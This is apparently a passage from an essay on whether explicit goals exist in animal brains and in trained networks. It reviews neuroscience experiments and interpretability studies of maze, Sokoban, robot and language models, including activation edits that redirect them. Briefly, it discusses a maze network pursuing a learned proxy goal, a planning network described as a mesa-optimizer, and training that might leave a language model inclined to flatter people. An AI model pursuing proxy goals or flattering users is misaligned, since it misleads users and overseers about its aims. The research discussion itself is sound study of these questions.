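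Knowing the rate, the researchers could look for neurons whose firing tracked value and not just the type or amount of juice. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (2022) describes three groups of neurons found in experiments like this. Offer value cells encode the value of one of the offers. Chosen juice cells encode which juice the monkey picks. Chosen value cells encode the value of whatever it picks, so they should respond about equally when the monkey takes one unit of grape and when it takes three of apple. In the 2006 study, the value signals did not depend on whether the grape juice was on the left or the right. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad concluded that the monkeys were choosing between goods, not between movements.

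*Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) reports that many studies of monkeys and people have since confirmed and extended the finding. Many neuroscientists took this finding to support the common currency hypothesis, that the brain converts every option to a single scale of value and then compares the results. According to *Representations of Value in the Brain*, the idea is appealing because economists' models assume such a scale and choices would not be consistent without one. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* questions the hypothesis but also reports brain imaging evidence for it. The same few regions respond to amounts of money, pleasant smells and attractive faces, and activity in one of them followed the rate at which people would trade money for attractive faces.

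A value signal by itself is not an explicit goal. A chosen value cell doesn't distinguish grape juice from apple juice, so it can't represent which juice the monkey wants. An explicit goal of getting grape juice would also need a representation of grape juice.

How much value signals matter also depends on the theory of desire. On one view, which *The Nature of Desire* (Lauria and Deonna, 2017) traces back at least to Aristotle, to desire something is to see it as good. A signal of how good the juice is then looks like a central part of wanting it. On the more common theory, which is based on action, the signal matters only if it helps move the monkey to take the juice.

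### The case against value neurons

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that the brain doesn't normally choose by computing values on a common scale, though they allow that it may do so when it has to. They point out that economists are usually agnostic about whether values exist in the brain. The economist Milton Friedman compared people making choices to a skilled billiards player, who plays as if he knew the geometry of every shot but needn't know any. An interpretationist could be equally agnostic about whether desires exist in the brain. Neuroscientists, however, have looked for values there.

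Hayden and Niv's first objection is that the supposed value neurons often respond differently to an option depending on the alternative. In a 1999 experiment by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. A value on a common scale shouldn't change with the alternative. Defenders of value neurons can reply that a neuron's firing rate is limited, so it may adjust its range to the available options. Some later recordings also found more stable responses. But Hayden and Niv think the simpler explanation is that the neurons signal a relative preference. If so, the comparison happens before they fire, and they can't be supplying the values being compared.

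Hayden and Niv also worry that neural activity related to something else could be mistaken for value. With only three or four options, some neurons that encode only which picture is on the screen will happen to respond most to the best option and least to the worst. Valuable options also attract more attention and lead to more vigorous movements. Hayden and Niv therefore propose a stricter test, which as far as they knew nobody had run. Suppose a monkey has learned that each of two pictures promises 0.1 ml of juice and that a third promises 0.2 ml. If its neurons encode value on a common scale, they should respond to the first two pictures together much as they respond to the third, even the first time the monkey sees the pair.

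If many of these neurons encode which reward is coming rather than its value, that would count against the common currency hypothesis. But it would support representationalism, because a representation of grape juice is a better candidate for part of an explicit goal than a number for the juice's value.

Hayden and Niv's own suggestion is harder for representationalists to accept. They think animals often learn directly what to do. One way is an "actor-critic" algorithm, in which one part, the critic, learns how much reward to expect in each situation. The other part, the actor, becomes more likely to repeat an action that turns out better than expected and less likely to repeat one that turns out worse. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. After enough practice, the actor's tendencies to perform them might be 0, 0, 1 and 0. The animal now gets as much juice as it can,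 but nobody could tell from these numbers that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first. The actor is like the cue-following delivery robot, which has a rule for what to do at each place and no destination mark.

There is some evidence that people learn like this. In a 2015 study by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, participants learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and which of two others brought punishments less often. When they then had to choose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one, they tended to choose the punishing one, even though it had never rewarded them. They would do this if they had learned to pick one option in each pair and avoid the other, but not if they had stored how good each option was on a common scale. Storing how good each option was compared with its partner could also explain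 their choice.

However, Hayden and Niv grant that these learning models need a common scale to add up rewards of different kinds. The brain might therefore use a common scale when learning what to do but not when choosing.

### What happens when researchers change the activity

Recordings show that a signal is present, but not that the brain uses it to choose. Several groups have tested this by stimulating or silencing the orbitofrontal cortex. *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (2020) defends the claim in its title. The 2022 study of value comparison found that weak electrical stimulation disrupted the comparison without altering the values of the offers. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (2020), Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues silenced part of the region in mice choosing between juices. The mice's exchange rates shifted erratically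 and their choices became less consistent.

Other results conflict with this. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports that silencing a neighboring part of the region had no effect on choices. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) describes earlier results from damaging or silencing the orbitofrontal cortex as conflicting. It adds that several other regions carry value signals, and that interfering with any of them also affects decisions. In one rat task that separated learning from choosing, the orbitofrontal value signals seemed to help the rats learn from rewards rather than directly drive their choices.

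These experiments make it likely that the orbitofrontal cortex contributes to at least some choices between juices. They don't resolve Hayden and Niv's main objection, because stimulation could disturb a comparison of relative preferences as easily as a comparison of economic values. The monkeys had also practiced trading one juice against another, which may be the kind of task that requires a brain to compute values.

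### Choices spread through the brain

In his 2012 paper *Making decisions through a distributed consensus*, the neuroscientist Paul Cisek proposed a way the brain could decide without a central list of values. As *Getting into predictive processing's great guessing game* explains it, several possible actions compete at once in many parts of the brain. Rules from the prefrontal cortex favor some of them, predictions of reward from the basal ganglia favor others, and so on. The brain decides when one area, not always the same one, commits to an action strongly enough that the others follow.

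Hayden and Niv give the example of honeybees, which choose a new home in a similar way. Possible sites differ in about twenty ways that matter to bees, such as size and exposure to wind. Each scout checks three or four of these, not very accurately, then returns and, if the site seemed good enough, signals how good it seemed. The sites compete for followers, and those with more followers attract still more. The swarm can choose well even though no bee has compared all the sites.

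A distributed decision can still involve explicit goals. Once a swarm has chosen a hollow tree, something in the swarm might well represent that tree as the place to go, even though no single bee made the decision. Cisek's theory is about how the brain selects an action, and the competing options could themselves be representations.

The best evidence of how widely decisions spread through a brain comes from the International Brain Laboratory. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports the collaboration's recordings from 139 mice in twelve laboratories, all using the same task. The mice saw a striped pattern on the left or right of a screen and had to turn a wheel to bring it to the center. They got water if they were right, and a burst of noise and a two-second wait if they were wrong. The probes covered 279 brain areas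 and picked up 621,733 neurons or small clusters of neurons, of which 75,708 were clearly single neurons.

In the tenth of a second before the wheel moved, about 4 percent of neurons responded differently depending on which way the mouse was about to turn it, even after the researchers controlled for what was on the screen. Only about 0.5 percent distinguished patterns on the left from patterns on the right just after they appeared. The areas with neurons that signaled the choice included the cortex, thalamus, cerebellum and brainstem. After the mouse responded, the researchers could tell from the activity of nearly every area whether the response was correct.

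The reward signals are hard to interpret because mice lick when they get water, and activity across the brain rose and fell in step with the licking, about ten times a second. Meshulam and colleagues think movement may explain more of the response than the reward. The choice signals came before any detectable turn of the wheel, so they don't have this problem, but they could still reflect preparation to move.

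The map also doesn't show the mice's desire for water, because they were working for water on every trial, whether they turned the wheel left or right. Comparing left turns with right turns can show how the brain settles on a way of getting water, but not what makes water the thing it is trying to get. To find that out, researchers have to change what the animal wants.

### Working for food that has lost its appeal

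In a procedure called outcome devaluation, psychologists train an animal to work for a food, make the food unattractive, and then see whether the animal keeps working. In a classic experiment published in 1982, Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. Some earned 100 pellets and others earned 500. Adams then gave some of the rats in each group pellets away from the lever and made them ill afterward with an injection of lithium chloride, which puts rats off whatever they have just eaten. Finally, he gave the rats the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced pellets.

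The rats that had earned only 100 pellets pressed less if the pellets had made them ill, but those that had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats that had never been ill.

Because no pellets came during the test, the rats couldn't learn to stop by pressing the lever and tasting a food they now disliked. To press less, the rats with less training had to combine their earlier knowledge that the lever produced pellets with their new dislike of pellets. Psychologists take this to show that a representation of the pellets was guiding them. The rats with more training had only the habit of pressing, which didn't depend on whether they still liked the pellets.

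Before the illness, both groups pressed for pellets and ate them. Someone watching could reasonably have said that both pressed because they wanted pellets. The difference showed only when the pellets lost their appeal, which is why the same kind of test is useful for machines.

Adams compared different rats, but the same animal can act in both ways. In 2003 Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau trained rats to press a lever for a long time in one setting and for a short time in another. After the rats had eaten their fill of a food, they worked less for it in the setting where they had trained little, but not in the one where they had trained a lot. Damage to one part of the prefrontal cortex made rats act out of habit in both settings. Damage to a neighboring part made even the well-trained behavior depend again on whether they wanted the food. So a rat can have both arrangements at once,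 and which one controls its behavior can depend on practice and setting.

The orbitofrontal cortex may help keep the brain's representation of an outcome up to date. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025) reports that neurons there respond to smells an animal has learned to associate with a juice, and respond less once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice.

A rat that keeps pressing a lever after the pellets have made it ill doesn't want pellets, even on a dispositional view, since it would presumably leave them uneaten. It therefore doesn't show that a habit can be a desire. The same rat is a harder case a day earlier, when it pressed out of habit and ate the pellets eagerly. A dispositionalist can say that it wanted pellets and that its habit was part of that desire. A representationalist can agree that it wanted them, provided that it also had a representation of them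 that could guide some of its behavior, but would have to deny that this desire caused most of its pressing.

### A goal direction in the fly's brain

The clearest known case of an explicit goal in a brain is much simpler. Fruit flies can walk in one direction for hundreds of body lengths by holding a constant angle to a distant landmark, such as the sun. In *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied how flies do this. They fixed each fly in place on a floating ball, so it could walk without getting anywhere, and surrounded it with a screen showing a bright vertical bar. When the fly turned, the bar moved as the sun would.

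Researchers already knew that a fly's EPG neurons work as a compass. A patch of activity moves around these cells as the fly turns, showing which way it is facing. Mussells Pires and colleagues looked at another group, the FC2 cells, which have a similar patch. While a fly walked steadily, both patches stayed still, so either could have been signaling the direction the fly was facing or the direction it was trying to go.

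To separate these, the researchers suddenly moved the bar by 90 degrees, as if something had spun the fly around. They selected the trials in which the fly then turned back to its old course, because it had presumably kept the same goal. When the bar moved in those trials, the patch in the compass cells moved by about 90 degrees, while the patch in the FC2 cells on average stayed where it was.

They then used light to activate FC2 cells at one of two places, about half the width of the structure apart. If the position of the patch sets the fly's goal, these two places should correspond to nearly opposite directions. The flies tended to take up a steady direction for each place, and the two directions differed by 166 degrees on average. Flies whose FC2 cells didn't respond to the light didn't switch directions in this way.

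A third group, the PFL3 cells, compares the two signals. In the researchers' model, the firing rate of each of these cells is

f(cos(H − H₀) + d cos(G − G₀)),

where H is the direction the fly is facing and G is its goal direction. H₀ and G₀ are the facing and goal directions to which that cell responds most, d is the strength of the goal signal relative to the compass signal, and f converts the total input into a firing rate. There are 24 of these cells in all, in twelve pairs. The two cells of a pair get the same goal signal but prefer facing directions on either side of it. One sends its output to the left side of the brain and the other to the right. If the fly faces to the right of its goal, the left cells fire more in total, and it turns left. When it is facing its goal, the totals are equal and it walks straight on. Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming a head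 direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*, studied the same cells, along with a related group.

The FC2 signal meets all three conditions for an explicit goal. Researchers can distinguish it from the compass signal, it represents a direction of travel, and the fly uses it to steer. In this respect the fly closely resembles the planner, which engineers can redirect by moving its destination mark.

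The signal may not be where the fly stores its goal, though, because the patch sometimes drifted while the fly's longer-term course seemed to stay the same. Mussells Pires and colleagues suggest that the memory could be in the strengths of the connections to these cells, or in molecules inside them. The goal is also only a direction. Flies walk like this when they are hungry and hot, so they are presumably trying to get somewhere better, but the direction doesn't represent food or a cool place.

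The fly doesn't use this system for everything. In another experiment, researchers blew air at flies from one direction for 30 seconds, and the flies turned to face it. After the air stopped and the researchers rotated the scene by 180 degrees, the flies turned back toward where the wind had come from. Flies with their compass cells silenced could still face into the wind while it was blowing, which takes only a reflex, but they didn't return to that direction afterward, which requires remembering it.

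*A neural circuit for wind-guided olfactory navigation* draws the same distinction between an insect following a cue that is always there, which may need only a chain of reflexes, and one returning to a remembered shelter, which has to represent where the shelter is. Following a smell falls between the two because the smell comes and goes. *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila* reports that when flies lose a smell and are about to go back to it, their FC2 cells signal the direction of its edge. So a small brain can pursue some ends by reflex and others by explicit goals, and can use the same cells for a series of goals.

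### Neurons that track progress

Some neurons are closely involved with a goal but don't represent what it is. El-Gaby, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure*, taught mice to collect water from four places in a three-by-three maze in a repeating order, then changed the four places many times. After many changes, the mice had evidently learned that the task was a loop, because when they first reached the fourth place in a new arrangement, they often went straight back to the first, though they had never made that trip in that arrangement.

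The researchers recorded from the medial frontal cortex and found that 74 percent of neurons there tracked the mouse's progress toward its next reward. One might fire when the mouse was halfway there, whether the trip was long or short and wherever the water was. Such a cell is like a progress bar, which shows that a download is half finished but not what the file is. Moving the patch of activity in the fly's FC2 cells changes where the fly goes. Making a mouse's "halfway" cell fire early, by contrast, might confuse the mouse, but the cell's activity alone couldn't direct it to a different corner.

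Some of the cells also tracked where the mouse had been. Such a cell might fire when the mouse was a fixed part of the way around the loop from a particular place, whatever it had done in between. El-Gaby and colleagues propose that groups of these cells work as memories of particular steps. They suggest that activity passes along each group as the mouse collects rewards, and that when the activity returns to the start of the group, it inclines the mouse to repeat the step. In support of this, how strongly a cell fired at the right moment helped predict whether the mouse would return to the place that cell tracked, sometimes tens of seconds later. This held even after they accounted for what the mouse had done on the previous ten trials.

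If that is right, the mouse's next destinations are represented by many cells together, and most of those cells also represent something else. These representations could still be explicit goals, since a goal can be spread over many neurons. But the evidence comes from recordings, and a pattern that predicts where a mouse will go might not cause it to go there. To match the evidence from the fly, researchers would have to change the activity for one step and see the mouse go somewhere else at the right time.

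### What human desires can settle

A theory of desire is probably wrong if it implies that people lack most of the desires we think they have. Suppose a woman has stopped at the same café on her way to work for ten years. At first she thought about the coffee and decided to go. Now she turns onto the café's street without thinking, much as the well-trained rats pressed the lever. We would still say she goes there because she wants coffee.

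This suggests an argument against requiring an explicit goal:

1. People have many ordinary desires that they usually act on out of habit.
2. In some of these cases, no single state both represents what the person wants and selects the actions that lead to it.
3. So if every desire requires one explicit goal that does both, people don't have some of the desires we all think they have.
4. It is more likely that the requirement is too strict.

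The second premise is the uncertain one, because most of the evidence for it comes from rats and monkeys, or from people making simple choices in laboratories. Nobody has traced a person's desire for coffee through their whole brain, so there may still be a pattern researchers haven't found.

A representationalist could also say that the woman has a stored representation of coffee, and that the habit is just how she usually gets it. When the café is closed, the representation guides her search for another one. That is plausible, but on Fodor's view a desire causes an action only when its representation does, so on most mornings it would be false that she turned into the street because she wanted coffee. The representationalist could accept this, or allow that a desire can explain an action by having set up, years before, the habit that now produces it.

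Desires that people form only when asked raise a similar problem. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people's preferences can change with the way an experimenter measures them. According to Hayden and Niv, they concluded that people construct preferences when asked rather than look them up. A representationalist would have to say that no preference existed before the question. A dispositionalist can say that one did exist if the person would have given much the same answer however the question was asked, and that otherwise there was no definite preference to find.

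The human case gives much less support to the opposite view, that dispositions are enough. The woman who goes to the café out of habit can also picture the coffee, look forward to it and change her plans to get it, so her case can't show whether a creature with only habits would want anything. Brain damage doesn't settle the question either. *Economic and social values in the brain* reports that damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, one of the regions with value signals, is associated with apathy, lack of initiative and indecision. But such damage can affect feeling, judgment and motivation together, so we can't tell from it which of them the desires depended on.

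So human desires give us a reason not to require a separate explicit goal for each desire. They don't settle whether something could have desires without any explicit goals, because nobody has yet found a person without such goals.

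## What goals have been found inside game-playing and robot networks?

Moving a patch of activity in a fly's brain changed the direction the fly walked. This kind of experiment is much easier on a trained network, because researchers can read and change any activation. Some of the earliest searches for goals were in small game-playing networks.

### Cheese in a maze

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that moves an agent through mazes. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever the agent reached a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right, so the network could have earned rewards by steering toward the cheese, the corner, or some mixture of the two.

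Mini and colleagues put the cheese elsewhere. In some mazes the agent went to the cheese, and in others it passed the turning and continued toward the top right corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, the agent reached the cheese 71.4 percent of the time. Three distances helped predict its choice: the distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the cheese to the square where the routes split, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to that square. A statistical model using these distances predicted the choice correctly 82.4 percent of the time. The straight-line distance to the square improved the predictions even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps, although the agent can't walk through walls. Which goal the network pursued seems to have depended partly on how close the cheese looked.

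The network processes its picture of the maze in channels, which are grids of activations laid out like the maze. About halfway through, it has 128 channels, and the researchers saw that eleven had high values wherever the cheese was. To test whether the network used these eleven, they replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. If the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the network's most probable move where the routes split changed in 40 percent of cases. If the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in only 11 percent, so the channels carried mostly the cheese's location.

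The researchers could also redirect the agent by raising a single activation, out of 32,768 at that stage of the network. The agent then often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. But they couldn't send it everywhere, and squares far from the route to the top right were the hardest to target. To measure their control, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and averaged the probabilities of the moves leading straight there. In small mazes the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese that they hadn't found.

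They also tried steering the agent by subtracting the difference that cheese makes to the activations. This made the agent much less likely to turn toward the cheese, but adding the difference had no effect. Adding a similar pattern for the top right corner drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the agent away. If these patterns set how strongly the network pursued each goal, we would expect both adding and subtracting to matter.

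Mini and colleagues call the eleven channels goal representations, but the channels might only record where the cheese is. If so, editing them would misdirect the agent without changing its goal, as a wrong map does to Levine's drone. Two results fit this reading. The agent sometimes ignored the edited location, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese, and subtracting the cheese pattern often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. But this network was never trained to do anything with cheese except go to it, so its goal may consist of nothing more than a record of where the cheese is.

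### Plans in a box-pushing game

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each one is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a network that plays Sokoban well without a built-in planning program or model of what pushes do. It has three main layers and runs through them three times, called ticks, before each move. The network solves more levels if it has to stand still for a few steps first, which suggests that it uses the time to plan.

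In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the plan by training probes on the network's activations at each square. The probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, if ever, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if ever. They did far better than probes given only the board, so the network had already computed much of this information. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows mostly formed routes from boxes to targets.

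The routes formed over successive ticks, with several pieces growing at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Sometimes an early route was blocked, and the network replaced it with a longer one or matched the box with a different target. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra ticks, the decoded plans became steadily better predictions of its later actions.

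To test whether the network's plans affected its behavior, they built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the network took the short route. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and its pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. Doing this in the third layer made the network walk the long way in 98.8 percent of trials and push a box the long way in 80.6 percent. Random patterns of similar size did so in 27.8 percent and 4.1 percent, respectively.

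Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, edited the network's plans on much harder levels. Their probe could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 percent accuracy. When they changed the planned direction of a box at its current square, the agent pushed it in the new direction in 49.3 percent of cases. When they tried all the other directions and counted a success if any of them worked without creating an obvious dead end, the figure was 82.5 percent.

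Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the plan without a probe. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 hold paths. Many of these stand for a single direction, so a high value at some square in a "down" channel means that a box there will go down. The researchers also worked out from the weights how the network builds a path:

1. The weights that first process the picture place short pieces of path next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
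2. Other weights extend each piece a square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. They favor going straight on over turning.
3. Obstacles produce negative values. The same weights pass these back along the path, which erases its last few steps and lets another route emerge.
4. Where two directions compete for the same square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

When the researchers erased what the path channels carried over from one moment to the next, the network's success rate fell by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent when they did the same to the other 37 channels. They also made the path-extending weights 1.4 times as strong, and a network trained only on 10-by-10 boards then solved a 40-by-40 level.

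### What are the plans for?

Representing a plan is different from representing the goal it serves, just as the hospital planner's forecasts are different from its destination mark. The Sokoban network clearly represents its moves, but it is less clear whether anything in it represents getting the boxes onto the targets as a goal.

Eight of the network's channels hold the positions of objects, mainly the targets. Like the cheese channels, they could show where the targets are without representing that boxes belong there. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues had also trained a probe to predict the next target. It scored 54.3, compared with 86.4 for the box-direction probe. But editing the activations to change the next target changed the agent's behavior in only 4.6 percent of cases. The probe could partly read the next target, but the network hardly used that information, at least in the form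 the probe had found.

Something in the network outlasts any particular plan. When the researchers forced a poor plan on it and then stopped interfering, it usually formed a better plan and followed it. This may be because some of its weights start a path at every target. A network with those weights will try to connect boxes to targets on any board, even if none of its internal states represents a solved puzzle. Its plans would then be explicit, but its goal would be a disposition to make plans of a certain kind. Training rewarded it only for solving Sokoban, so it didn't need a separate representation of its goal that someone could change.

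Taufeeque and colleagues go further in their 2025 paper, describing the network as a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a learned objective by its own internal reasoning. Since stronger paths beat weaker ones, they think the path values also measure how good each move is. This measure differs from the training reward, which took off 0.1 for every step. The path values don't fall as a path gets longer, and short routes usually win only because they connect to the target sooner. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. Still, a score for competing moves is more like the value signals in a monkey's brain than a representation of what the moves are for.

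### Robots that take instructions

Vision-language-action models are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A robot controlled by one may have to fetch a banana one time and an apple the next, so it can't have a single goal fixed in its weights. If two instructions lead to different behavior in the same scene, the network's activations must differ between them.

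Often, however, the scene alone shows which task to do. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, studied five such models, mostly in simulation. On one set of tasks, a model called OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 96 percent of the time with no instruction at all. Another, π0.5, completed a task in 29 of 30 trials after the researchers told it not to. Yet probes on the late layers of all five identified the kind of instruction a model had received with over 99 percent accuracy, so the models encoded the instruction even when it had little effect on their behavior. But when one scene allowed several tasks, removing the instruction cut π0.5's success rate from 92.6 to 5.8 percent.

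Grant and colleagues then tried to supply a goal without an instruction. They replaced the instruction with filler words and edited the activations at those positions, using patterns recorded under the real instruction. With one such pattern added at layer 2, π0.5 completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 trials. It completed 139 with the real instruction, 12 with the filler alone and 2 with a pattern from another task. Edits in layer 5 also worked, but earlier attempts in layers 9 and 13 had failed. The researchers restored goals in four of the five models, though some needed a different pattern at each word. In OpenVLA-OFT the edit did hardly better than the filler. Grant and colleagues didn't test whether an edit could override a conflicting instruction. Their patterns came from the same scenes, so the edits restored goals that the models already pursued there.

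In *Editing the Goal*, Perales Valdes and Garg (2026) tested whether editing the activations of π0.5, a robot network, could override its instruction. One simulated scene had a black bowl on a stove and another on a wooden cabinet. The instruction was to put the bowl from the stove on a plate. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a few features from a large stock. At the word "stove", they switched off the features most specific to that word and switched on those for "wooden cabinet", without changing the text. When they did this at the first layer, the robot moved the bowl from the cabinet in 20 of 20 runs. It never did so when they switched on random features instead.

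Other results were more mixed. In the mirror-image scene, editing the same number of features worked in only 8 of 20 runs, although editing a larger set worked in all 20. With another type of autoencoder, random features sometimes did as well as the chosen ones, mostly because the random edits were so large. Adding twice the average difference between the two words' activations, which doesn't require an autoencoder, also redirected the robot in 8 to 10 of 10 runs.

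An edit at the first layer is also much like changing the word itself, so edits at deeper layers are more informative. Perales Valdes and Garg replaced all of the word's activations at one layer at a time. This worked up to layer 6 when the instructions differed in an object's location, but only up to layer 2 when they differed in which object to move. When they also replaced the activations for the rest of the instruction and for the camera images, it worked up to layer 13 (the layers are numbered 0 to 17). Presumably, by the layers where replacing the word's activations alone stops working, the network has copied the goal to other positions, including those for the images. Someone who checked only the word in a middle layer could wrongly conclude that the network had no explicit goal.

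*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes three kinds of edit to MolmoAct2, a model that controls a robot. The robot was told to pick up one of two objects on a table. The researchers could turn its first predicted movement toward the other object by editing the noun in an early layer, the image positions in a middle layer, or the position from which the model reads out its action in a late layer. Each edit had at least 83 percent of the effect of replacing the full activations. Only the noun edit looks like a change of goal. Editing the image positions is more like changing the model's information about where the objects are, and the late edit is more like changing its next movement directly.

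The noun edit also worked over whole tasks. The researchers told the robot to put one object in a basket and kept the edit in place throughout. The robot went for the other object in all 60 trials and got it into the basket in 93.3 percent of them. They tested the other two edits only on the first predicted movement.

Another experiment by Grant and colleagues shows why the late edits need separate tests. While a real robot arm did one task, they recorded activations from the part of π0.5 that generates movements. They then told the arm to do a different task and copied the recorded activations in. The arm did the recorded task in all 26 trials for one pair of tasks, and in 18 of 26 when they swapped the two tasks. When they moved the object 10 to 15 centimeters, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials and closed on empty air or whatever block was there. The copied activations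 therefore specified a place to reach rather than an object to pick up.

### Ends from instructions and ends from training

The interventions show that these networks use the cheese channels, the Sokoban paths and the early activations at an instruction's goal word. The evidence is weaker for the next target in Sokoban, which researchers could partly read from the network but barely use to change its behavior. Researchers could also read the type of instruction from a robot's late layers, but that doesn't show that those layers use it.

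The goal word is the network state most like the planner's destination mark, because it determines which of several possible goals the robot pursues. That goal comes from the instruction, while training supplies the tendency to act on it and often a default task when there is no instruction. The maze and Sokoban networks received no instructions, so their goals came from training. The maze network's goals included a corner that mattered only because the cheese used to be there.

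Robots can also learn ends that no instruction mentions. π0.5 tries again after a missed grasp, and *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* describes a feature that is active at such moments. The researchers used the feature to find similar moments in the training data, then trained a new version of the model with those moments excluded, which removed only 1.38 percent of the data. When someone closed the robot's gripper too early, the new version took several times longer than the original to reopen it, though it still completed every ordinary task in 20 trials. Because the researchers changed the training data and not the feature, the feature may only register that a grasp has failed. The robot could have learned a disposition to try again from its examples without representing a goal.

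## What goals have been found inside language models?

Language models, like robot networks, can get their goals from instructions or from training. A user might ask for the shortest way through a maze, or training might leave a model with a tendency to flatter people. Researchers have looked inside models for such goals and for related plans and preferences. Some have only read a model's activations, while others have also changed them.

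### A goal given in the prompt

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, as it moved through text mazes. Each maze was a grid of symbols, with # for a wall, A for the model's position and G for the goal. The prompt explained the symbols and told the model to reach G in as few steps as possible. The model could see the whole grid and reasoned briefly before each move.

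The model made more mistakes in larger and more cluttered mazes. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference, so the model apparently had no bias toward any one corner, unlike the network Mini and colleagues studied.

When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs. It made few bad moves in these mazes, but 75 percent of those went toward the key. Nobody could have predicted these detours from the stated goal alone. Arghal and colleagues suggest that training had taught the model to associate keys with progress, as in video games, and that the goal in the prompt didn't always override this. The prompt may be part of the cause, because it explained at some length that the model must pick up the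 key before it could open a door.

To find out what the model represented, the researchers trained probes on its activations from just before it began to reason. Given these activations and the coordinates of a square, a probe had to classify the square as the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. A nonlinear probe got about 70 percent of squares right. It did best on 11-by-11 grids, where it got 75.7 percent right and a linear probe got only 39.1 percent. A linear probe adds up the activations with different weights, whereas a nonlinear one can combine them in more complicated ways and so does more of the computation itself. The map was therefore not very explicit by Kirsh's strict standard, which counts information as explicit only if it is easy to extract. It was also blurred. The nonlinear probe usually labeled the goal's square correctly but often labeled neighboring squares as the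 goal too.

On average, 82.5 percent of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, 57.9 percent were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the mistakes came from a faulty map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. But even more of the model's moves, about 87 percent, were optimal in the real maze, including most of those that were wrong on the decoded map. The grid remains available in the prompt, so the model may not depend on the map the probe found.

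Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once. It got the first move right 41.5 percent of the time from activations recorded before the reasoning and 66.5 percent of the time from those recorded afterward, compared with 25 percent for guessing. It got all of the first five moves right at most 7.3 percent of the time, which is poor but far better than the 0.1 percent expected from guessing. The model had evidently computed a little of its route in advance.

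To test whether the model used any of this, the researchers tried activation patching. They paired small mazes that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and shared no optimal first move. Copying layer 7, 15 or 23 alone from one maze's run to the other's never changed the model's move in 456 runs. Copying all the layers at once did change it, but only at the text of the grid or just before the answer. The first is much like showing the model the other maze, and the second may only copy a decision the model has already made. So the experiment did not find a state that works like the planner's destination mark. There might still be one spread across several layers, or in a layer earlier than 7, since edits to the robot networks worked best in early layers.

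The probes decoded part of a plan and the location of G, the goal. Like the cheese channels in the maze network, the representation of G might record only a location. The prompt states the goal, and the model acts on it, but Arghal and colleagues did not find anything inside the model that marks G as the place to reach.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Poems let researchers look for a goal that the prompt doesn't state. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku writes the second line of a rhyming couplet, it often picks the rhyme first and writes toward it, rather than looking for a rhyme when it gets to the last word. In one couplet, the first line ended with "grab it" and the model ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

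When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended with "habit". In 25 other poems, they injected a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the next line with the injected word in 70 percent of cases. For example, it had followed a line about moonlight with one ending in "night", but with "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." Injecting a word elsewhere in the text had no such effect.

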